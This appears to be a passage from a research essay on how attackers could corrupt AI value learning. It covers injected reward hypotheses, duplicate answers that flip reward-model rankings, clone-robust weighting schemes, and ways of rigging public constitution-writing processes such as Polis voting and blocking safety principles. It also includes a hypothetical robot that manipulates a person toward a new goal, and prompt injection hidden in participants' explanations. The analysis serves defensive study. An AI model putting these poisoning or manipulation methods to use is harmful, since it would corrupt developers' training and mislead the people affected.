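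More evidence from the designer leaves fewer such gaps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as independent observations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the system choose the most informative reward functions for the designer to compare. This substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in test environments. A question about gravel would expose the injected candidate, but an attacker who knows what the designer has been asked can pick a terrain the questions didn't cover.

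### Why simplicity does not identify the reward

A complexity penalty will not solve this problem either, because a rule against gravel takes about as many bits to write as a rule against lava. A penalty strong enough to suppress the false warning about gravel also suppresses the true one about lava.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a deeper reason to distrust simplicity. They consider a system that has complete information about what a person would do in every situation and must infer what the person values. It has to split the behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour.

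Preferring the pair with the shortest description does not reliably pick out the correct one, because several absurd pairs are very short. In one, the person values nothing and follows the observed behaviour. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do. A program can build either pair from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. It can also reverse both halves of the correct pair, which describes someone who wants the opposite and always goes about it in the worst way. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length does not solve this problem.

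They illustrate the difficulty with a poker player, also called Alice, who calls Bob's bet. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want his money and have calculated that his hand is probably weak, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is strong.

The reversed pair would be the most useful to an attacker, and it doesn't depend on the claim that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. One could object that their argument would also undermine simplicity in physics, where one could split the history of the universe into absurd laws and starting conditions.

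Inverse reward design normally excludes the reversed reward by assuming that the designer is reasonably competent. A competent designer who wanted the robot to avoid the target would be unlikely to write a reward for reaching it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to relax their competence assumption to allow for designers' systematic mistakes. An attacker could then submit the opposite of Alice's reward with an account of her mistakes that explains her choices, and neither those choices nor a complexity penalty would count much against the combination.

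Capping the scores would not be enough either, since every reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's model already lies between −1 and 1. They describe a robot that can manipulate a person into pursuing a new goal, and that gives a small credence, say 0.01, to the hypothesis that the new goal would then be what the person really wants. Leaving the person alone is worth 0.600 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The robot can pick a new goal that is easy to satisfy, so that manipulation is worth 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.599, judged by the person's original goal, if it is false. Manipulation then has an expected value of 0.603, so the robot manipulates, and an attacker would only have to get the hypothesis onto the robot's list to cause this.

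### Recent work on corrupted rewards

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to study an attacker who inserts candidates into a robot's prior or list of possible rewards. In the closest studies, the attacker corrupts the evidence the agent learns from. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), an attacker alters the rewards that an agent observes in a fixed fraction of time steps. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker sees each human preference label and can reverse a limited number of them. The learner knows an upper limit on the number of reversals but cannot ask for the same label twice.

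*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) replaces the list of candidates with every reward that has a given correlation with the written one across the situations a reference policy visits. An attacker therefore has no list to extend or fill with copies. The agent maximises its score under the worst of these rewards. Across tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalised departures from the reference policy.

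The gap in the lava example remains because the correlation doesn't limit rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case in those situations can be arbitrarily bad. To keep the agent from becoming too cautious, Liu and colleagues also tried restricting rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic task. This would stop an attacker from inventing a penalty for something outside the feature list. But the restricted version lost some of its advantage when they tested it on rewards that used features missing from training.

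## Near-duplicate answers in reward-model training

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of a list of answers, and has no list of value hypotheses for an attacker to extend. Adding near copies of one answer to that list can change the reward even if everyone who compares the answers is honest. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved this for the standard training method.

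Near-duplicate answers occur even without an attacker. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model tends to favour a few ways of answering a question, so a sample of its output contains the same substantive answer in many wordings. The number of wordings depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the answers as well as on what people prefer. Procaccia and colleagues name adversarial manipulation as another possible cause of such imbalance. They also point out that crowdworkers at Anthropic could write questions on any topic. A crowdworker with an agenda could presumably use this freedom to elicit one kind of answer repeatedly.

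### From comparisons to scores

The usual method assumes that each answer x has a score r(x) and that people prefer x to y with probability

P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. An answer whose score is 1 higher than another's should win 73 percent of their comparisons, and one whose score is 2 higher should win 88 percent. Training looks for the scores that minimise

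−Σ p(x,y) log P(x beats y) + (λ/2) Σ r(x)²

where p(x,y) is the share of comparisons between x and y that x actually won. The first part is small when the scores make the observed results likely. The second part, known as regularisation, pulls every score towards zero. Without it, the score of an answer that never lost would rise for ever.

At the minimum, a small change to any one score makes no difference to the total, which implies that for every answer x

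Σ_y p(x,y) = Σ_y P(x beats y) + λ r(x)

The left side adds up x's observed win rates against all the answers on the list (against itself, an answer scores one half). The right side depends on x only through r(x) and increases with r(x), so an answer with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this makes reward learning a form of the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they beat the others on the ballot.

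The result is exact only if people have compared every pair of answers and training can give each answer any score. A real reward model is a neural network that has to score answers nobody has compared, so its ranking only roughly follows the win rates.

Comparisons also don't reliably show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose everyone in one population prefers b to a by 0.69 points, so a wins a third of the time. In another population, half the people prefer b by 13.8 points and the other half prefer a by 0.69. The first half almost never choose a and the second half choose it two times in three, so a again wins a third of the time. On average, b leads by 0.69 points in the first population and by about 6.6 in the second, but the comparisons look the same. Procaccia and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no training method can reliably recover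 people's average rewards from comparisons, however many there are.

As with voting rules, an attacker therefore gains almost nothing by inflating the stakes, but people who really have more at stake lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and badly harms the few who need the grant.

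### How one copy changes the winner

To show that the standard method is not robust to copies, Procaccia and colleagues constructed a population of three groups who judge three answers. The first group, 40 percent of the people, ranks the answers a, b, c. The second, 30 percent, ranks them c, a, b, and the third, also 30 percent, ranks them b, c, a. Each group scores its first choice at ln 100, its second at ln 10 and its last at 0. The table gives the resulting win rates.

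| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Of the three answers a, b and c, answer a gets the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of c gives every answer one more opponent. Because b does better than a against c, the copy adds 0.64 to b's total and only 0.45 to a's, which moves b into first place.

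An attacker who wants b to win should therefore copy c, which b usually beats. Copying b itself would add 0.64 to a's total and only 0.50 to b's, which would widen a's lead. Because the copies are of c, a reviewer who searched the data for suspicious repetition of the winning answer would find none.

The copy changes the order only because a single reward has to represent groups with different values. If everyone's choices followed one common set of scores, the higher-scoring answer would have the better record against any opponent, so no selection of opponents could reverse the order.

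Duplicates can still change the ranking when developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority verdict before training, as Halpern and colleagues report many do. The ranking then depends on how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In this example, each answer starts with one win. Because b beats c, adding a copy of c gives b a second win and breaks the tie in its favour.

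The next stage of training can magnify a small change in reward. An idealised version of that stage multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If two answers differ in reward by 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by about 1.6 when β is 5 and by about 148 when β is 50.

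Procaccia and colleagues also tested the effect on text with the prompt "Describe Paris". They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write short descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and had the same model play three types of annotator. These types matched the groups in the proof in their proportions and preference orders, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons of these descriptions. A second dataset of the same size also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which served as a near copy of food. The researchers turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, trained small neural networks to predict the reward, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

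Answers about romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset, and answers about art had the highest in the second, even though people's tastes had not changed and the descriptions of art in Paris had not improved.

Procaccia and colleagues designed the experiment to demonstrate the mechanism. They simulated the annotators and added the near copies themselves, and the contest between romance and art was close. They say the experiment does not show how common such copies are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably mix the topics more evenly. The experiment and the proof together establish a vulnerability in reward learning, but they do not show that anyone has exploited it.

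If developers are ranking models by their answers, the copied item may also be a whole model. According to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), it is relatively easy to copy a model and fine-tune it slightly. A company could then improve one model's rank by entering several versions of a weaker model that the first model usually beats.

### Weighting answers by the space around them

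Developers can merge exact copies before training, but generated answers rarely repeat word for word. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones. Roughly, for any chosen tolerance, adding an answer close enough to an existing one must change no existing reward by more than that tolerance, and the two answers' rewards must differ by no more than the same tolerance. The definition assumes that the observed win rates match the true ones, so it does not cover attackers who falsify comparisons.

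Their remedy gives each answer a weight and multiplies the term for each comparison by the weights of both answers. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list, so an answer in a crowded area gets little weight. If c and its copy split the weight that c had alone, a stays ahead of b in the example above.

In an example that illustrates the weights, three answers sit at corners of a square with sides of length 1. A near copy of the answer at (1,1) is then added at (0.9,1).

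| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1), the near copy | – | 0.395 |

The two other answers lose little weight, which is the purpose of the method. But because the copy lies between the original and the rest of the square, it takes 94 percent of the pair's weight and raises the pair's total from 0.375 to 0.420.

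Moving the copy closer to the original makes the division more uneven. At a distance of 0.01, the original's share is only 0.0025, but if the two coincide, the tie rule gives each 0.1875. This hardly matters for rewards, since two nearly identical answers win nearly the same comparisons. It would matter a great deal for value hypotheses, because an attacker could write a near copy that differs from the original in one important case.

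Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights is robust in their sense, provided that people's rewards change gradually from one answer to a similar one. In the Paris experiment, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same when restaurants were added. The theorem covers only one new answer at a time and does not limit the combined effect of many copies. How close the new answer has to be to an existing one depends on the answers already present.

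The weights also depend on what counts as the space of possible answers. For the main Paris result, the researchers used a cube with many dimensions, much of which doesn't correspond to a sensible description of anything. The method also worked with a narrower space around the observed answers. But weighting each answer by how much of the space is closest to it favours unusual answers. Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 1, with nine answers spread from 0 to 0.2 and one at 1. Everything above 0.6 is closest to the lone answer, so it gets a weight of 0.4, against 0.1 if all ten counted equally. An attacker could exploit this with a single outlandish answer and no copies.

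### Weights that work for any distance

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) start from the properties that a fair set of weights ought to have. Their main application is scoring AI models on a collection of tests, where several similar tests would favour models that happen to do well on them. They take the distance between any two items as given and propose five requirements:

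- Positivity: every item gets some weight.
- Symmetry: items in equivalent positions get equal weight.
- Clone fairness: items that are close together get similar weights.
- Continuity: moving the items slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near copy of an item has almost no effect on items more than a set distance away.

The weights in the square violate clone fairness, because two answers only 0.1 apart get weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that an attacker could use such a weighting scheme to shift all the weight from an original answer to a crafted copy.

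One might also want a group of near copies to keep exactly the total weight that the original had, but this conflicts with the other requirements. Suppose one item is far from a tight group of three, so the group should get half the total weight. If the three form an equilateral triangle, symmetry gives them one sixth each. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as copies within the group and get one eighth each, while the third gets a quarter. The third keeps twice the weight of each of the others even if the group shrinks until all three are nearly identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore protect only distant items, so a group's total can change at the expense of its neighbours.

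The first solution treats every point in space as a voter who divides one vote equally among the items within some distance of it. This meets all five requirements, but only in Euclidean space, and exact weights are hard to compute for long lists.

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) remove these limits in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, which concerns campaigns that flood social media with variations of one message. They choose a radius r and link every two items whose distance is at most r. Items belong to the same class if they are linked to each other and have exactly the same links to everything else. In the simplest version, each class gets an equal share of the weight and divides it equally among its members. The final weight of an item is its average over all radii from 0 up to a limit α:

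weight(x) = (1/α) ∫ w_r(x) dr

where w_r(x) is the weight at radius r. (The general version can count some radii more than others.) Averaging avoids having to pick a single threshold for what counts as a copy.

Suppose a list has four items, all more than α apart, and an attacker adds 96 exact copies of one. That item and its copies make up 97 of the 100 entries, so they get 97 percent of the total weight under equal weighting. Under class-uniform weighting, there are still four classes, so the item and its copies together get 25 percent, as the item did before.

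Near copies do somewhat better. Suppose α is 1 and the original and its variants are all the same distance apart. Each variant then forms its own class at radii smaller than that distance, but they all form one class at larger radii.

| Distance between variants | Share with 1 variant | Share with 96 variants | Share with a million variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
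| 0.5 | 32.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 97% | nearly 100% |

An attacker gains a lot by spreading variants far enough apart to count as separate items, but almost nothing by going from 96 variants to a million if they stay close together.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If there are n original items and every variant lies within a distance ρ of the item that the attacker is promoting, the campaign's share is at most

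(original weight of all items closer than α to the promoted one) + 2n²ρ/α

The number of variants does not appear in this limit, so an attacker cannot get around it by producing more of them. But the limit is very loose. In the second row of the table, where n is 4 and ρ is 0.1, it is 3.45, which rules nothing out because no share can exceed 1. With 30 original items, the second term alone exceeds 1 unless ρ is smaller than α/1,800. The table shows that the method performs much better than the limit guarantees.

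Simulations in the same paper support this. In one, an attacker added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26 posts. Under equal weighting, this campaign would take up nearly half of the feed. The new weights cut its share to about that of a few independent posts. In random feeds of 30 posts, the campaign's share levelled off as the campaign grew. All the posts were points on a plane, so the simulations don't show how well any measure of distance would work on real text.

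### Counting the hypotheses that really differ

Ecologists have long faced a similar problem. A forest with a hundred species of beetle is less diverse than one with a hundred species from every branch of life. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) sets out a family of measures, devised by Leinster and Cobbold, that take account of how similar the species are. Each pair of items i and j has a similarity Z_ij, here between 0 for completely different and 1 for identical. If item i has a share p_i, the diversity of order q is

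D = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

where (Zp)_i is the average similarity between item i and an item drawn at random. The order q determines how much rare items count. For q = 2, D is simply 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly drawn items. One can read the result as an effective number of distinct items, and its logarithm is a form of entropy that takes account of similarity.

This could reveal mass duplication, as in the hundred-entry list. With every entry weighted equally, D is 100 if all entries are counted as completely different. If the 97 identical entries are counted as the same, D falls to 1.06 for q = 2, so the list is barely more diverse than a single item. A system could raise an alarm when the number of entries grows much faster than D.

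A designer could instead choose the weights that maximize D, the problem studied in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015). For the hundred-entry list, this gives each distinct item 25 percent, the same as class-uniform weighting. When all items are completely different, it gives them equal weights, as the ordinary principle of maximum entropy does. Berriaud and Wattenhofer present their requirements as extending that principle to items at varying distances.

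But maximising diversity gives little weight to compromises. Suppose three hypotheses lie on a line, with a similarity of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.64 between the two ends. The weights that maximise D for q = 2 are about 45 percent for each end and 9 percent for the middle. An attacker could therefore weaken a moderate theory by submitting one theory on each side of it. Class-uniform weighting would give each of the three a third, because the middle one has links that the ends lack until the radius is large enough to link all three.

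### Applying the weights to value hypotheses

A system could apply the same weights to moral theories or reward functions, since the mathematics doesn't require the items to be answers or posts. Each hypothesis's weight would serve as its prior. The system would first need a way to measure the distance between hypotheses, and both papers by Berriaud and colleagues leave that choice to others. For news feeds, where money depends on visibility, Berriaud and colleagues want the distance to be transparent and agreed on.

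The scale of the distance also affects D. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a common conversion from distance to similarity, e^(−ud), where u is a scaling factor. For two equally weighted hypotheses at a distance of 1, D is 1.05 if u is 0.1 and 1.99 if u is 5, so the choice of u determines whether they count as roughly one hypothesis or two. An attacker who can influence u could merge rival theories, or separate variants of a favoured one, without submitting any hypotheses.

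The designer must also decide whether to compare what hypotheses state or what they recommend. Comparing wording is easy with current language models but unreliable. "Never deceive a user" and "Never deceive a user unless the operator asks" differ by a few words but give opposite verdicts in the cases that matter most. An attacker can also have a language model restate one theory in a hundred ways that share few words. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary text similarity may be vulnerable to this kind of rewording.

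The distance between two theories could be the share of test cases in which they recommend different actions. Wording would not affect this distance, so two theories stated in different terms would be at distance zero if they agreed on every test case.

An attacker can still exploit the limits of the test set. Suppose a system has four theories with 25 percent each, and the attacker submits 96 theories that match one of them on every test but recommend something harmful in a situation the tests leave out. The class keeps its 25 percent, but the original is now one of 97 members, so it has about 0.3 percent and the forgeries have 24.7. Weighting by nearby space could be worse, since a single well-placed near copy can take almost all of the original's weight.

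Berriaud and Wattenhofer treat copies alike because they assume no information that would distinguish an original from its imitations. A system that keeps records has such information, and could give the whole class's weight to the member its designers approved, so that forgeries would gain nothing. This provenance check would also deny weight to an honest newcomer's improvement on the approved version.

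Wording and verdicts are hard to combine into one measure of similarity. If two hypotheses count as copies only when they are close in both, an attacker can make copies count as distinct by varying just one. If closeness in either is enough, the measure may violate the triangle inequality, which the proofs rely on. For example, A can be close to B in wording and B close to C in verdicts, while A and C are close in neither.

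Attackers can also spread their variants out on purpose. Berriaud and colleagues offer a partial answer for social media, where posts that differ too much stop reinforcing the same claim. A platform can therefore estimate how far apart useful variants can be and choose α accordingly. This does not work for a system that maximises expected choiceworthiness, because theories based on unrelated principles can still add their support to the same action. The designer could instead measure distance by the theories' verdicts in the decision at hand, but then all theories that favour the same action would count as copies, and their agreement would carry no more weight than one theory's support.

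Honest theories can also lose weight if they resemble the one being copied. Suppose a system with α = 1 holds four theories. X and Y are 0.5 apart, and the other two are far from X, Y and each other. Under class-uniform weighting, X and Y start with 20.8 percent each and the others with 29.2 percent each. If an attacker adds 96 exact copies of X, the two distant theories keep their weight, but Y falls to 12.7 percent, while X and its copies rise to a combined 29.0 percent. Y loses weight because, at larger radii, it belongs to the same class as the copies and shares that class's weight with all of them. An attacker could therefore weaken a moderate theory by copying a similar but more extreme one.

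The new weights can also discount the views of people who independently reached the same conclusion. In the simulated feed of 26 posts, they also discounted a cluster of six similar posts by unconnected users. Berriaud and colleagues accept that if the distance measure cannot separate genuine agreement from coordinated activity, "any protection against redundancy necessarily affects both".

For value hypotheses, this could discard important evidence. Suppose six people judge a moral question with two possible answers, each is right nine times in ten, and all six agree. If they judged independently and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are 9^6 to 1, or 531,441 to 1. If five of them copied the first, the odds are 9 to 1. The six judgments are identical either way, so measuring the distance between them can't show which odds apply. The system would need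 information about who had seen whose answer before answering.

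## Written principles for AI models drawn from public submissions

A developer that invites the public to propose rules for its models can record who proposed what. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public participation in AI. About a thousand Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a language model on the rules that won broad support. Neither Anthropic nor CIP reports an attempt to rig the process, so one can only infer from its design what an attacker could have done.

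The training method was Constitutional AI, in which a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The list of principles is called the constitution. It contains no credences or scores, and the model has to work out how to trade off conflicting principles. An attacker therefore cannot inflate the stakes by writing a large number, but could try to add a principle to the list, repeat one, or keep one off.

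### Recruitment and submission

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults as a sample representative of the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers had also considered advertising on social media and asking people in their own networks, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post that preceded the paper. They chose a sample to get a representative result, but it was probably also their best protection against an attack. If all 5,000 members of an activist group had answered an open call alongside 1,002 other people, the group would have had 83 percent of the votes. A random draw of 1,002 from roughly 260 million adults would have had about a 2 percent chance of including even one member.

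People usually sign up for commercial survey panels rather than being chosen at random, and one person might sign up under several names. The organisers knew participants only by a random ID, so the panel company was presumably responsible for catching duplicates. Anthropic also removed "invalid participants" from the data before using it.

To take part, people had to pick generative AI from two lists, one of topics they had recently discussed with friends or family and one of topics they had read about in the news. In pilots without these questions, the organisers received more spam and off-topic statements. The questions tested familiarity with AI but did not check identity, so one person could have passed repeatedly using multiple accounts.

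Participants then used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on each other's statements. The organisers had seeded it with 21 example statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. They doubt that these examples made much difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Huang and colleagues report that this rule reduced duplicates and nonsense. It would slow down a person operating many accounts by hand, but would barely slow down a program that votes automatically. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

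### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and reworded some that it would otherwise have removed. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." After moderation, 275 statements remained.

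Submitting many paraphrases of one principle would probably have failed at this step, because moderators could remove a statement just for being a duplicate. But they had to recognise duplicates by hand, which is feasible for a thousand statements but not for a million. At that scale they would need automatic similarity weights, which have the weaknesses already described. An attacker could also use the rule to block a rival principle by submitting a weak version of it early, so that a better version submitted later looked like a duplicate.

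Polis next sorted the participants into groups by how they had voted. It placed each person on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and an algorithm divided the map into two clusters. Each statement s then received a score for group-aware consensus, or GAC:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

A statement's score is the product, over the groups g, of the estimated probability that a random member of each group agrees with it. A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other scores only 0.38. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Two opposed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective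 welfare, both missed the cut-off for lack of consensus between the groups.

With two groups, a statement needs about 85 percent agreement in each to pass, so an attacker would need many false votes to get a divisive principle through. If votes are spread evenly across statements, roughly 70 people in each group vote on each one. If half of those voters in each group agree with a statement, an attacker would need 328 false votes in favour, 164 in each group, to raise its score from 0.25 to the cut-off. The false accounts in each group would also have to vote like its genuine members on other statements, or Polis would not place them there.

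Blocking a popular principle takes far fewer false votes than adding a harmful one. If 90 percent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81, and nine false votes against it in one group are enough to keep it out of the constitution. False accounts that all voted alike might even form a group of their own. If every member of that group rejected a statement, its score would fall to about zero however everyone else voted. The rule protects minorities from being outvoted by letting a small group block a statement, so an attacker with few accounts would do better to keep a safety principle out than to add a harmful one.

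An attacker could also attach an unpopular idea to a popular one, because people voted on whole statements. One genuine submission asked the AI to stay objective and to encourage users to look at other sources. The organisers split it, and it contributed to two principles, although nobody had voted on the halves separately.

Finally, three people independently merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by discussion. Thirteen statements about reliability and honesty became eight, and six about avoiding harm became three. Huang and colleagues did this so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. In its post, Anthropic was less certain about this choice, because keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

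The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. If training uses each principle equally often, each has 1.3 percent of the influence. A principle mistakenly included in ten wordings instead of one would have 12 percent. The eight principles on honesty together have nearly 11 percent, though "do not lie" and "admit to flaws" are arguably different ideas.

### What the new principles changed

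Anthropic trained a public model with the 75 principles and a standard model with the 58, keeping everything else the same. Human raters compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
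| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

A model with a 22-point Elo lead wins about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Its answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

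Ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal one injected principle, since replacing the whole constitution barely affected general ability. A single principle may still matter in the situations it covers. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and when asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused while the standard model wrote one. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a difference and did not measure how closely either model followed its principles, so it is only suggestive evidence that one principle can change a model's behavior.

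### Voting under several names

A voting rule that made extra accounts useless would remove the need to check identities. A rule is false-name-proof if no one gains by voting under several identities. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) studies a weak version, in which the extra ballots repeat the voter's own ranking, and a strong version, in which they can be anything. It combines the weak version with participation, the requirement that no one does better by not voting.

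Suppose a voter adds a second identity with the same ranking, which has no ties. False-name-proofness requires that the voter not prefer the new result to the old one, and participation requires that the second identity not prefer the old result to the new one. Since both have the same ranking, the two results must be identical. The rule therefore ignores repeated ballots, so 999 votes for A against one for B count the same as one vote each. If the rule also treats A and B alike, it has no basis for choosing between them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can meet all three demands without an element of chance.

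Adding randomness to the voting rule helps very little. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer identified every lottery that satisfies the strong version along with participation and equal treatment of voters and options. With some fixed probability, such a lottery picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options and chooses the one that all voters prefer. If even one voter disagrees with the rest, a coin toss decides between the two, however large the majority.

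Writing a constitution means choosing a set of principles. Fioravanti and Massó showed in 2024 that false-name-proof rules for choosing a set, under which no one gains by voting from extra accounts, exist if every voter judges each principle regardless of which others are adopted. The rules that treat all principles alike adopt a principle either if anyone votes for it or only if everyone does. An attacker needs just one account to add any principle under the first rule or block any principle under the second, which is the only reason extra accounts don't help.

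Even these rules fail if voters care about combinations of principles, for example if someone wants a free-speech principle only alongside one against harassment. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule that asks voters only for their favourite set of principles can then be false-name-proof, satisfy participation, treat the principles alike and let any set win, all at once.

Another approach is to make voting require money or effort, as some blockchain projects do to deter duplicate identities. The 30-vote minimum on Polis was a small requirement of this kind, although it applied to proposing statements rather than voting. A requirement demanding enough to stop a well-funded attacker would exclude many honest people first.

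Identity checks ensure that each vote comes from a different person, so a rule for choosing principles can use vote counts. They do not stop a thousand real people, each with one account, from agreeing in advance how to vote. They also do not show whether 500 verified people who submit the same sentence thought of it separately or copied it from a campaign's website. Inviting participants at random limits organised groups better, because a group cannot choose which of its members are invited.

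Copied wording is also not a sign of bad faith. Under one principle in the public constitution, the AI should choose the response least likely to hurt anyone through action or inaction. The wording comes almost unchanged from the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Checking the participant's identity would not have revealed that source.

### Rankings and criteria instead of proposed rules

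OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) kept outsiders further from the text of the rules. About 1,000 recruits in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on subjects where people disagree, but they did not edit the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI chose the prompts, and each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time.

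OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. In the other, a reasoning model drafted changes from the rankings and explanations and kept those that brought the Model Spec closer to participants' rankings. Staff reviewed the proposals, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

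Under this design, an attacker with many accounts could distort the rankings but could not insert a sentence directly into the rules. The automated version adds a vulnerability that Polis lacked, since participants' explanations go to a language model that might follow instructions hidden in them. OpenAI does not report that this happened, and the internal review could catch it. The review also gives the company's staff the final decision, which reduces the public's influence as well as the attacker's.

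*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria that participants in the same study had used to judge answers. For each prompt, a participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add others. Nobody else saw these additions, so only the participant who wrote them rated them. After filtering, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

In the full version of the dataset, a criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one author rates 10 contributes as much as one that 16 people rate 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. If 16 accounts each added a paraphrase of the same criterion and rated that paraphrase 10, the paraphrases would contribute 160 in total, compared with 20 if they were merged into a single criterion with 16 raters.

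A shorter version of the dataset merges redundant criteria and keeps at most four compatible ones per prompt, favouring those with the highest average ratings. Merging makes it less effective to submit the same criterion in different words. But whoever writes a new criterion still sets its average rating alone, so one extreme rating could presumably get it included unless the human reviewers objected. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data for studying disagreement and diagnosing models' behaviour, so an injected criterion would distort a measurement before it affected any model.

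Developers still write the rules for their main models. Askell and colleagues credit Claude's current constitution to many people at Anthropic and beyond, and to several Claude models. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes leading developers' process for settling such questions as internal and opaque, with "a handful of employees" in charge. Anthropic also collects opinions on a much larger scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Someone with many Claude accounts could probably have entered this study more easily than they could have joined a recruited panel. But the interviews did not ask people to vote on principles, so any effect on Claude's values would be indirect.

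### What provenance checks cost

Checks on participants exclude some people whom the rules will affect. The AI-familiarity questions limited participation to people who had recently both read about and discussed generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. The organisers adopted these filters to get usable answers. Checking official documents would also exclude people who have none or do not trust an AI company with them.

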